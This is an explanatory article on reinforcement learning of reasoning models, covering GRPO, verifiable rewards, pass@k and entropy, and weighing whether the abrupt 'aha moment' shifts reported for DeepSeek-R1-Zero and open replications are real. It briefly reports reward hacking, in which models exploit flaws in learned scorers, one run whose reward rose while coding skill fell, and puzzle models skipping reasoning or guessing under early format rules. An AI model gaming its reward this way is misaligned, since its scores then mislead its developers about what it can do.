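# Abrupt behavioral shifts during reinforcement learning of reasoning models

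## How is a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Developers usually build one with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to problems, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Between 2024 and 2026, several developers reported abrupt changes during this kind of training, in which answers grew much longer, models began to check and revise their own work, and scores jumped after long flat stretches. Researchers disagree about whether such changes are genuine transitions in the model, effects of the prompt or the measurement, or increases in something the model already did. Telling these apart requires knowing what the training does at each step and what its charts plot.

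### From text prediction to a base model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely. Because the draw is random, the model can produce different answers to the same problem, and reinforcement learning depends on that variation.

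The probabilities come from pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. In its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reports building reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Many developers follow pretraining with mid-training, a shorter stage on a selected mixture of text. The mixture tends to contain general text with extra code, mathematics and instruction-style text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists reasoning and handling long contexts among the abilities that developers use the stage to strengthen. The term is recent and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on second-hand evidence, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and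 Posttraining Distributions* (2025) provisionally defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training.

A base model is the model produced by these stages, before instruction fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It may already have learned from many worked solutions in its training text.

A base model continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with desired responses, so that it answers in the intended form. Developers can also use SFT to teach chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), early attempts to teach this relied on explanations written by people, which were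 expensive to collect. Researchers later found that prompting a model to work step by step was enough to produce such reasoning, and that models could train on reasoning they had generated.

### Scoring answers with a program

The older form of reinforcement learning for language models uses human feedback. People rank answers, and developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict the rankings. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. An answer verified as correct earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns 0. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published training recipe, introduced the name, although earlier work had applied the idea to mathematics.

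In DeepSeek's version, the model must state its answer to a math problem in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule can compare it with the reference answer. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. For programming problems, software runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it found them open to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scorer. DeepSeek gave a second reward, equally weighted, to answers that put their reasoning between prescribed tags, so part of an early rise in reward may reflect better formatting.

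The accuracy check covers only the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward long reasoning or the word "wait". If such habits spread during training, it is presumably because correct answers contained them more often than incorrect ones did, or because of some side effect of the update rule.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe. Zero-RL skips SFT and starts RLVR directly from a base model. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. The company skipped SFT because it believed that the human-written solutions used in SFT often lack explicit reflection and verification, so imitating them may narrow what the model tries.

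DeepSeek trained the final model, DeepSeek-R1, in more stages. According to Marjanović and colleagues, it first fine-tuned the base model on curated chains of thought and ran RLVR on the result. It then went back to the base model, fine-tuned that on about 800,000 examples, many of them generated by the first model, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek favored curated chains that included reflection and verification, so SFT partly taught those habits to DeepSeek-R1. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they can only have come from the pretraining text, the wording of the prompt or the reinforcement learning.

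### One training step

Each training step begins with sampling. The software picks a batch of problems and places each in a template, the fixed text that surrounds every problem. The template for DeepSeek-R1-Zero describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part between its own pair of tags. The model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, then generates several complete answers to each problem. Each answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per problem at temperature 1, with an initial limit of 32,768 tokens each.

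Next the checker scores every rollout, and the software compares the scores within each group. The usual rule for the comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If a group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

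where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, and 2 of 8 rollouts end in the right answer, 408. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that divides by G − 1 inside the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead.) The same arithmetic for other outcomes looks like this:

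| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

A correct rollout gets the largest positive weight when it is the only success in its group, so each correct rollout counts most on problems the model seldom solves. When all 8 rollouts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. Such a zero-advantage group gives no learning signal. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, excludes these groups through a condition in its objective. The number of these groups depends on how hard the problems are for the model.

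The software then updates the parameters to raise the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one. When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, though versions of the method differ in how they weight long answers against short ones. If a rollout includes a false start but still reaches the correct answer, the update reinforces the false start along with the step that corrected it, and only averaging over many rollouts can separate the two.

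Two methods limit the update. The first is clipping, which comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO. For each token, the software divides the new probability by the probability at the time of sampling, multiplies this ratio by the advantage, and gives no credit for moving the ratio past a set limit. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* illustrates this with limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a successful rollout has become 20% more likely, a further increase earns no more credit until the next round of sampling. DeepSeek chose a far looser limit for the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, and warned that a tight limit can discard the signal from many tokens while a loose one may make training unstable.

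The second device, the KL penalty, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. It is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could drift far from its starting point over the whole run. *DAPO* drops the penalty, as does *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), the latter on the grounds that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or counterproductive.

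PPO computes advantages using a value model, a second network, about the same size as the policy, that predicts the eventual reward from a partial answer. GRPO omits this network and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. This saves memory and computation, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it usually requires sampling far more answers per problem.

### Measuring success and variety

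Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single sampled answer is right, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k samples. Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

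$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio on the right is the fraction of k-sample subsets of the n samples that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 8 samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

Pass@1 and pass@100 can differ widely. Chen and colleagues' programming model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. A problem that a model solves on one try in a hundred has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@100 of about 0.63. Training that makes such rare successes routine can greatly raise pass@1 without enabling the model to solve any new problems. The comparison also depends on the sampling temperature. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because higher temperatures produce more varied samples, which help only when a single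 success is enough.

Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At position t it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_{t,j}\,\log p_{t,j}$$

where p_{t,j} is the probability of the j-th token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, two tokens at 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69. One token at 0.99 and another at 0.01 give about 0.06, and complete certainty gives 0.

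At most positions in a chain of thought, the next token is nearly certain. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generate over a million tokens on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. Word endings and fragments of formulas had low entropy, while words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had high entropy. Wang and colleagues called the high-entropy tokens forking tokens because the reasoning can take different directions there. They then varied the temperature at those tokens separately from the rest. Lowering it at the forking tokens hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it at the other tokens.

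### Reading the curves of a training run

Developers monitor a training run by plotting a few curves. The reward curve shows the average score of the rollouts in each step, and it fluctuates because each step uses different problems. Developers also measure held-out accuracy by testing the model at intervals on problems outside the training set. They can date a jump in this accuracy only to the interval between two tests. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the held-out test was the 2024 AIME, and DeepSeek plotted both pass@1 and the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 samples. The vote is a stricter measure than pass@16 because the right answer has to be the most common one, not just appear once among the samples.

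Answer length is the average number of tokens per rollout. For its curves, DeepSeek measured length on the training problems and accuracy on a different set of questions.

The entropy curve shows token entropy averaged over the rollouts. It tends to fall because reinforcing successful answers concentrates probability on them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of this fall. When entropy drops very low, the rollouts become so alike that the model stops exploring new lines of reasoning, which researchers call entropy collapse. Reward can keep rising while this happens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a run with an agent trained to search, in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The paper's chart interpolates between logged points, so it doesn't show whether the fall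 was gradual.

The horizontal axis of a training chart usually counts steps, and in *DeepSeek-R1* a step is one update of the model's parameters. Each update of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 in all, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The model generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, and the software split them into 16 batches, one per update, so the whole run had about 650 rounds of sampling. A change that takes 100 steps on the chart spans about six of those rounds. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per problem and made only one update after each round. Because a step is a different amount of training in different runs, a rise that looks abrupt on one chart might look gradual on another.

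## What sudden changes were reported in the first large runs?

The public record begins with OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced the reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024. OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to recognize and correct its mistakes, to split difficult steps into simpler ones, and to change its approach when the current one wasn't working. The announcement doesn't include figures on how often o1 did any of this at different stages of training, so outsiders couldn't tell whether these behaviors appeared suddenly or gradually.

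The one training chart in the announcement suggests gradual improvement. It plots accuracy on the AIME against the computation used in training, and OpenAI described the rise as smooth. But the chart shows only separate points, and its computation axis is logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same width. A brief jump late in training could therefore fall between two points.

OpenAI disclosed little else. Users of o1 saw a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chains for signs of misbehavior. It published a few sample chains from o1-preview, an early version. Marjanović and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't release the training recipe either, which led other researchers to speculate about it.

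### What DeepSeek plotted for R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave researchers far more to examine. It released DeepSeek-R1-Zero and described the training procedure, though it kept the training data private. It first reported the work in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the revised version published in *Nature* that September, includes details that change the interpretation of some of the curves.

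The run's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. DeepSeek left instructions to reflect or to follow a particular strategy out of the prompt template to observe what the model would develop without them. The template did require a reasoning process before the answer, so the prompt accounts for at least some of the written reasoning.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME began at 15.6%. The final figure was 71.0% in the preprint and 77.9% in Guo and colleagues' version, the latter about twice the 37.8% average of human competitors. With majority voting, it was 86.7% in both versions. Both describe accuracy as "jumping" from the starting value to the final one, but the word refers to the size of the whole gain, and in the preprint DeepSeek called the increase steady and consistent.

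The average length of answers to training problems grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues report in their methods section that they raised the limit on each rollout from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200. They state that accuracy and answer length both jumped substantially at that step as a result. They also wrote that the growth in length was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which contradicts their account of the higher limit.

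The clearest dated jump in the run came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. A rollout that hits the limit stops before it gives an answer, and presumably earns no accuracy reward. Doubling the limit lets some of those rollouts finish, which can raise both accuracy and average length before the model has learned anything new. Over the following steps, training could also reinforce long answers that the old limit would have cut off. To separate the two effects, DeepSeek could sample from a copy of the model saved just before step 8,200 under both limits, so that any difference in the answers would come from the limit alone.

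The change may also explain why the *Nature* version reports a higher final accuracy than the preprint, if DeepSeek measured the preprint's figure before raising the limit. The limit stayed the same for the first 8,200 steps, so the steady growth in length during those steps needs another explanation.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known evidence from the run is a single answer. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root and squares again, which gives

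$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$$

After a gap in the printed text, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the original equation and starts squaring again.

DeepSeek attributes the answer to "an intermediate version" of the model and gives no step number. One answer can't show how common such interruptions were or when they began. It also doesn't show that the interruption helped, because the equation above is correct, the printed part of the second attempt repeats the same algebra, and the text breaks off before a final answer.

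The meaning of "aha moment" also changed between the two versions. In the preprint, it refers to a phase in which the model learns to spend more tokens on a problem by reevaluating its first approach, as in the example above. In the later version, Guo and colleagues kept the example but characterized the moment by "a sudden increase in the use of the word 'wait'", which they called a distinct change in reasoning patterns. The new description is easier to test because DeepSeek plotted how often the model used the word over training.

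The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* includes plots of how often the model used words that signal reflection during training. Three people each proposed such words and merged their lists into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". DeepSeek found that the combined count rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. But "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

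The combined count is weak evidence of more reflection because DeepSeek does not adjust it for answer length, and longer answers contain more words of every kind. If answers grew tenfold while the count grew sevenfold, the ten words became less frequent per token. The list also includes "but" and "however", which often appear in text that involves no checking.

Longer answers alone can't explain the rise of "wait" so easily, because the word started near zero. But the spikes begin at about the point where DeepSeek doubled the length limit, and rollouts that had hit the old limit may have been the ones with the most restarts. Occasional use from step 4,000 shows that the word was already spreading before the limit changed, so the evidence for a sudden change rests on the later spikes.

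### Length, reflection, reward and collapse

Later reports describe abrupt changes in answer length, reflective behavior or reward, or a collapse of training. Each of these can be mismeasured in its own way.

Response length is the easiest change to measure because software can count tokens exactly. But the average length depends on the token limit, and it can rise because most answers get a little longer or because a few get extremely long.

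Reflective behavior is harder to measure because researchers have to detect it in text. A model can write "wait" and then change nothing, or correct an error without using any such word. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a replication of the R1-Zero method in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never adopted the conversational tone of DeepSeek's example. Counting uses of "wait" could have missed those corrections entirely.

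A jump in reward can be in the average over many problems or in the score on one problem. DeepSeek's published accuracy curves for R1-Zero are averages. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5, accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Level 4 rose from about 78% to 95% and level 5 from about 55% to 90%. Most of the later improvement therefore came from the harder problems, but a smooth average could still conceal sudden gains on individual problems. Training scores on individual problems wouldn't reveal a long plateau followed by a jump either, because the run covered the training set only 1.6 times and most problems came up once or twice.

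DeepSeek reported no collapse, meaning a sudden and lasting loss of reward or coherence, during R1-Zero's training, although the model's answers were often hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. In DeepSeek's early trials, smaller models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters showed no meaningful improvement on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek doesn't say when the repetition began, so it isn't clear that these runs broke down suddenly.

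A run can also deteriorate while its reward goes up. When DeepSeek trained a model against a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward climbed over about 700 steps while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, declined. Yang and colleagues use the term "reasoning collapse" for a failure within a single answer, which mixes languages or repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. A finished model can produce such an answer even if its training never collapsed.

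### Three readings and how to test them

An abrupt change in a training chart can mean that the model acquired a new way of solving problems over a short stretch of training (a genuine transition). It can also come from the prompt, the settings or the way researchers measured the result (an artifact). On the third reading, amplification, the base model already had the behavior and training made it more frequent. The three readings make different predictions:

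| Test | Genuine transition | Artifact | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the metric, the prompt or the random seed | The shift remains, perhaps at a different step | The shift shrinks or disappears | An increase remains, but it is smaller if the prompt already brings out the behavior |
| Sample the base model many times | The behavior is absent or too rare to matter | With the right prompt or scoring, the base model does nearly as well as the trained one | The behavior appears at a low rate, more often in correct answers |
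| Look for a change of rate at a definite step | Growth speeds up at a step where no setting changed | The jump coincides with a new setting or a threshold in the scoring | Growth is steady in relative terms, with no special step |

DeepSeek published curves from only one R1-Zero run. Repeating the training with another random seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws, would show how much of the result was chance. But few groups could have repeated it at full size, because the run used 512 graphics processors for about 198 hours, at an estimated cost of $202,000.

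The rarer a behavior is, the more samples from the base model are needed to find it. Suppose a base model backtracks in 1 of every 1,000 answers. A researcher who reads 100 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. At that rate, R1-Zero's first round of 8,192 rollouts would contain about eight examples. Training can therefore reinforce a behavior that a small test of the base model missed.

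Looking for a definite step can mislead in a similar way, because steady amplification can look sudden. Suppose every round of training doubles the odds of backtracking (the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't). Starting from 0.1%, its frequency reaches about 3% after five rounds, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. On an ordinary chart, the behavior seems to arrive between the fifth and tenth rounds, even though every round had the same effect on the odds. Plotting the logarithm of the odds gives a straight line. A genuine transition would bend that line upward at a step where the developers had changed nothing. Real runs are less regular than this, so a single bend is weak evidence of a transition unless it recurs with other seeds.

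By these tests, the R1-Zero evidence for a genuine transition is weak. The timing of the jump in length and accuracy at step 8,200 fits the artifact explanation. The rise of "wait" looks abrupt in DeepSeek's count of that word alone, but the combined count of all ten words looks gradual. The model may have switched to "wait" from another way of introducing a correction. However, common words could easily hide a real change in a rarer one in the combined count, since its chart runs to 14,000 occurrences and the chart for "wait" only to 1,400.

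DeepSeek's explanations point partly to a genuine transition and partly to amplification. Guo and colleagues suggest a transition when they write that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". In the supplement, DeepSeek comes close to describing amplification. It says that the mathematics and code in the pretraining text had exposed DeepSeek-V3-Base to a large amount of written reasoning. The base model could therefore propose plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out and strengthened the good ones.

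DeepSeek also found many answers written by OpenAI's models on the web pages it used for pretraining. These answers are unlikely to include o1's chains of thought, because DeepSeek puts the base model's knowledge cutoff at July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, and OpenAI kept the raw chains hidden. To check whether RLVR works without pretraining on reasoning models' output, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and 18.1% of the 2025 ones, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version.

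DeepSeek took this as further evidence that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself. The experiment makes it unlikely that the gain depended on copying o1. But Qwen2-Math-7B could have learned to check and correct its work from human text, because people also write out these steps when they solve problems. Accuracy scores don't show how often the model did this before or after training. Sampling the base model directly is a better test of amplification, and other researchers have since done this with DeepSeek-V3-Base.

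## Did small open replications see the same changes?

In the months after DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint, university and company groups tried the R1-Zero recipe on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most saw answers grow longer and reflection become more common. Of the seven projects compared here, only one reported a sudden change at a particular training step. Another group looked for one and didn't find it.

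The cheapest replication was *TinyZero*. A team led by Jiayi Pan, a Ph.D. candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on multiplication and on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Given 3, 7 and 50 and the target 71, for example, a player could answer 50 + 3 × 7. According to the project's summary, the model developed self-verification and search "all on its own" for less than $30. Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* repeated the claim. The summary gives no counts of either behavior. Checking is also more useful in Countdown than in most tasks, because first attempts often miss the target and simple arithmetic is enough to show that they did.

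*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ran one recipe on ten base models, using school and competition mathematics. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with PPO. *DAPO*, from ByteDance, and *SRPO*, from Kuaishou (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), both started from Qwen2.5-32B, on which DeepSeek had also tried its own method. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the recipe to questions about images.

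| Project | Starting model | Task | Algorithm | Steps | Longer answers? | More reflection? | Sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TinyZero* | 3B base model | Countdown, multiplication | — | — | — | Yes, without counts | — |
| Xie and colleagues (Logic-RL) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Logic puzzles | REINFORCE++ | 3,600 | Yes, from 500 to 2,000 tokens | Yes, by word counts | No |
| Zeng and colleagues (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 10 base models, 0.5B to 32B | Mathematics | GRPO | About 100 | In 9 of 10 models | In some models | No dated jump |
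| Hu and colleagues (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5B to 32B | Mathematics and reasoning | PPO | 1,200 for the 32B model | Yes | Yes, by reading answers | Yes, near step 680 |
| *SRPO* | Qwen2.5-32B base | Mathematics, then code | Modified GRPO | Over 1,000 | Yes, mainly on mathematics | Yes, by word counts | No |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B base | Mathematics | DAPO | About 5,000 | Yes, with pauses and declines | Yes, by examples | No dated jump |
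| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B base | Spatial questions about images | GRPO | 1,500 | Yes, after an early drop | One example | No dated jump |

A dash means the project's summary omits that detail. The step count for DAPO is an estimate based on two comparisons. The DAPO team needed half as many steps as DeepSeek did on the same base model, and the Kuaishou team puts DeepSeek's total at about ten times Kuaishou's.

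The evidence for reflection varies a lot in quality. *DAPO* states that checking was virtually absent early in training and became distinct later, and calls this an entirely new mode of reasoning. In one of its examples, the model interrupts a geometry solution with "wait a moment" and reconsiders an angle. In another, it calculates that 54.75 people own all four items, points out that the number must be whole, and tries a different method. The second answer corrects a real error without the word "wait", which makes it better evidence of self-verification than DeepSeek's famous example. But examples from late in training can't show whether the behavior was absent earlier or just rare.

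The Kuaishou team counted words and phrases that signal rechecking ("double check"), hesitation ("wait", "but") or exploration ("another way"), and found that their use rose gradually from a low level. But the reward dropped abruptly when the team added programming problems after 840 steps of training on mathematics alone. The drop came from the new data, since the model hadn't trained on code before, and the reward then climbed steadily.

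For the image model, Zhou and colleagues give one example, an answer that expresses doubt about the model's judgment of a bed and a doorway. Average length fell at first, because training quickly suppressed the HTML code that the base model had been writing, and then grew. Accuracy rose from 31% to 59% on their main test, and from 0.16% to 54% on questions about which object is closer to the camera. If those questions offer two choices, guessing would score about 50%, so the base model was probably failing to give usable answers and the trained model did little better than chance.

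### An acceleration near step 680

Hu and colleagues made the strongest claim of a sudden change. On every benchmark they tracked for their 7-billion-parameter model, they reported "step moments", points at which reward and answer length suddenly increased. They rewarded only correct answers, without a format reward or a KL penalty. Each training step used 64 rollouts for each of 128 problems and updated the policy once.

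The researchers looked for reflection by searching the answers for five markers: "wait,", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively," and "however,". They plotted the average length of correct answers that contained at least one marker, alongside the average length of all answers and the training reward. All three curves began to rise faster around step 680. The researchers read answers from before and after that point and judged the reflection in the later ones to be more pronounced. They said the phenomenon needed further investigation.

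No change in the published settings explains the timing. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, and the only later stage, 100 steps on especially hard problems for the 32-billion-parameter model, began after step 1,100. Step 680 also doesn't match the point where problems would start to repeat. At 128 problems per step, one pass takes roughly 1,000 steps for the full set of about 129,000 problems and about 445 steps for a smaller set of 57,000 that the team also used. This makes step 680 a better candidate for a genuine transition than step 8,200 of R1-Zero, where DeepSeek had just doubled the length limit.

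The three curves are not independent evidence, though. The average for all answers includes correct answers with reflection markers, so growth in their length raises both length curves. The curve for correct answers with markers measures their length, not how common they were, so the frequency of reflection could have risen smoothly while length accelerated. Hu and colleagues stress that answers with markers were longer than average throughout training, but longer answers would contain more markers even if the markers meant nothing. The reading of answers from before and after step 680 is informal evidence, with no reported count and no check that readers could tell the two sets apart without knowing the step.

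The paper's descriptions are also mixed. It calls the growth of reward and length steady at every model size, and the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model generally steady, but it also reports step-like increases in that model. The chart showing the acceleration doesn't give the model's size. A bend in a mostly smooth curve would fit all of these descriptions, but that is a weaker claim than saying a new ability suddenly appeared.

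### Steady change in a puzzle-solving model

Xie and colleagues tested whether an "aha moment" occurs at all. They generated fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters, each with a single correct solution that a program could check. They trained the model with REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, needs no value model. A fully correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1.5, while correct formatting earned another point and incorrect formatting lost one. The team tightened the format rules after the model skipped its reasoning or guessed repeatedly under earlier versions.

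The model's average success rate on test puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. Its answers grew almost linearly from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps. Over the first 1,800 steps, reflective words such as "check" and "verify" became more frequent without sudden jumps, as did conversational phrases such as "let's", the word "yet", and Chinese words in English answers. Self-reflection, exploration of alternatives and verification were already visible by step 10. Xie and colleagues concluded that the process "likely lacks a sudden 'aha moment'", and cited a similar conclusion from Oat-Zero, a pilot study that had sampled base models directly.

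The observation at step 10 is more informative than the smooth curves. With a batch of 8, the model had by then trained on only about 80 puzzles, fewer than Open-Reasoner-Zero used in a single step. Several new reasoning habits are hard to learn from so few examples, so the starting model probably had them already. This supports amplification and is expected of an instruction-tuned model, which had learned from many worked answers before the run.

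The main run started from an instruction-tuned model, so it is not a test of zero-RL. The team also trained a base model in the same way. Its reward and accuracy developed almost identically, but its answer length grew faster. The team chose the instruction-tuned version for the main run because it was slightly more accurate.

Word counts are hard to interpret here too, because the same word could indicate useful checking in one model and confusion in another. In this run, answers with "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher than answers without them. Answers with "recheck", one of the five markers in Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored lower, possibly because the model used that word when it was unsure.

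The two reports contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Hu and colleagues saw a bend in reward and length, while Xie and colleagues saw no jump in the use of certain words, so both could be right about their own runs. Comparing them directly would require word frequencies from Open-Reasoner-Zero around step 680, or a puzzle run started from a base model and measured with the same three curves.

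### Why the replications differ

Whether the same changes appeared depended mostly on the starting model. In Zeng and colleagues' runs, verification and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50%, as labeled by GPT-4o. Verification also rose severalfold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed these behaviors from the start, and the rates changed little, although the models' answers became longer and more accurate. In *SimpleRL*, a talk on the same project, Zeng, Huang and colleagues warned that nearly all open replications of R1 used Qwen models and that their conclusions might not apply to other models.

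The results disagree about Qwen2.5-32B. The base model showed strong reasoning behavior from the outset in SimpleRL-Zoo, but almost no reflection early on in *DAPO* and *SRPO*. The projects used different templates, test problems and definitions of reflection, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Until someone applies the same measure to all three setups, claims that reflection was absent at the start of training depend partly on how each team looked for it.

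Prior instruction tuning had mixed effects. It made little difference in Logic-RL. When Zhou and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of their image model, accuracy rose, but the answers shrank to a generic sentence and a choice. Directly rewarding length made the answers longer but not more accurate. In SimpleRL-Zoo, fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning limited how much verification and backtracking the model later developed.

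The same model can give opposite results depending on how hard its training problems are. Zeng and colleagues sorted their training problems into three levels of difficulty, with about 8,000 problems in each. On the hardest level, Mistral-7B rarely earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did best on the hardest level, and its answers became shorter on the easiest. Subject also matters, since answers barely lengthened when the Kuaishou team trained only on programming problems. The model often wrote code without reasoning first.

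The token limit caps how long answers can grow. It was 700 tokens for the image model, 4,096 for Logic-RL, 8,192 for most of SimpleRL-Zoo and 20,480 for DAPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model in SimpleRL-Zoo whose answers didn't lengthen, can handle only about 4,000 tokens, so many of its answers were cut off. Growth can also be misleading. The original Mistral-7B's answers got longer during training, but many hit the limit, and on inspection they were incoherent text in several languages.

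None of the papers describes repeating its main runs with different random seeds, so they can't show how much of the difference between two runs is due to chance. *DAPO* warns that small changes in data or settings can grow through repeated updates into large differences in outcome. Group size, the number of rollouts per problem, affects this instability. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B with a group size of 1 or 4 instead of 8 or more, response length sometimes rose sharply with no gain in accuracy.

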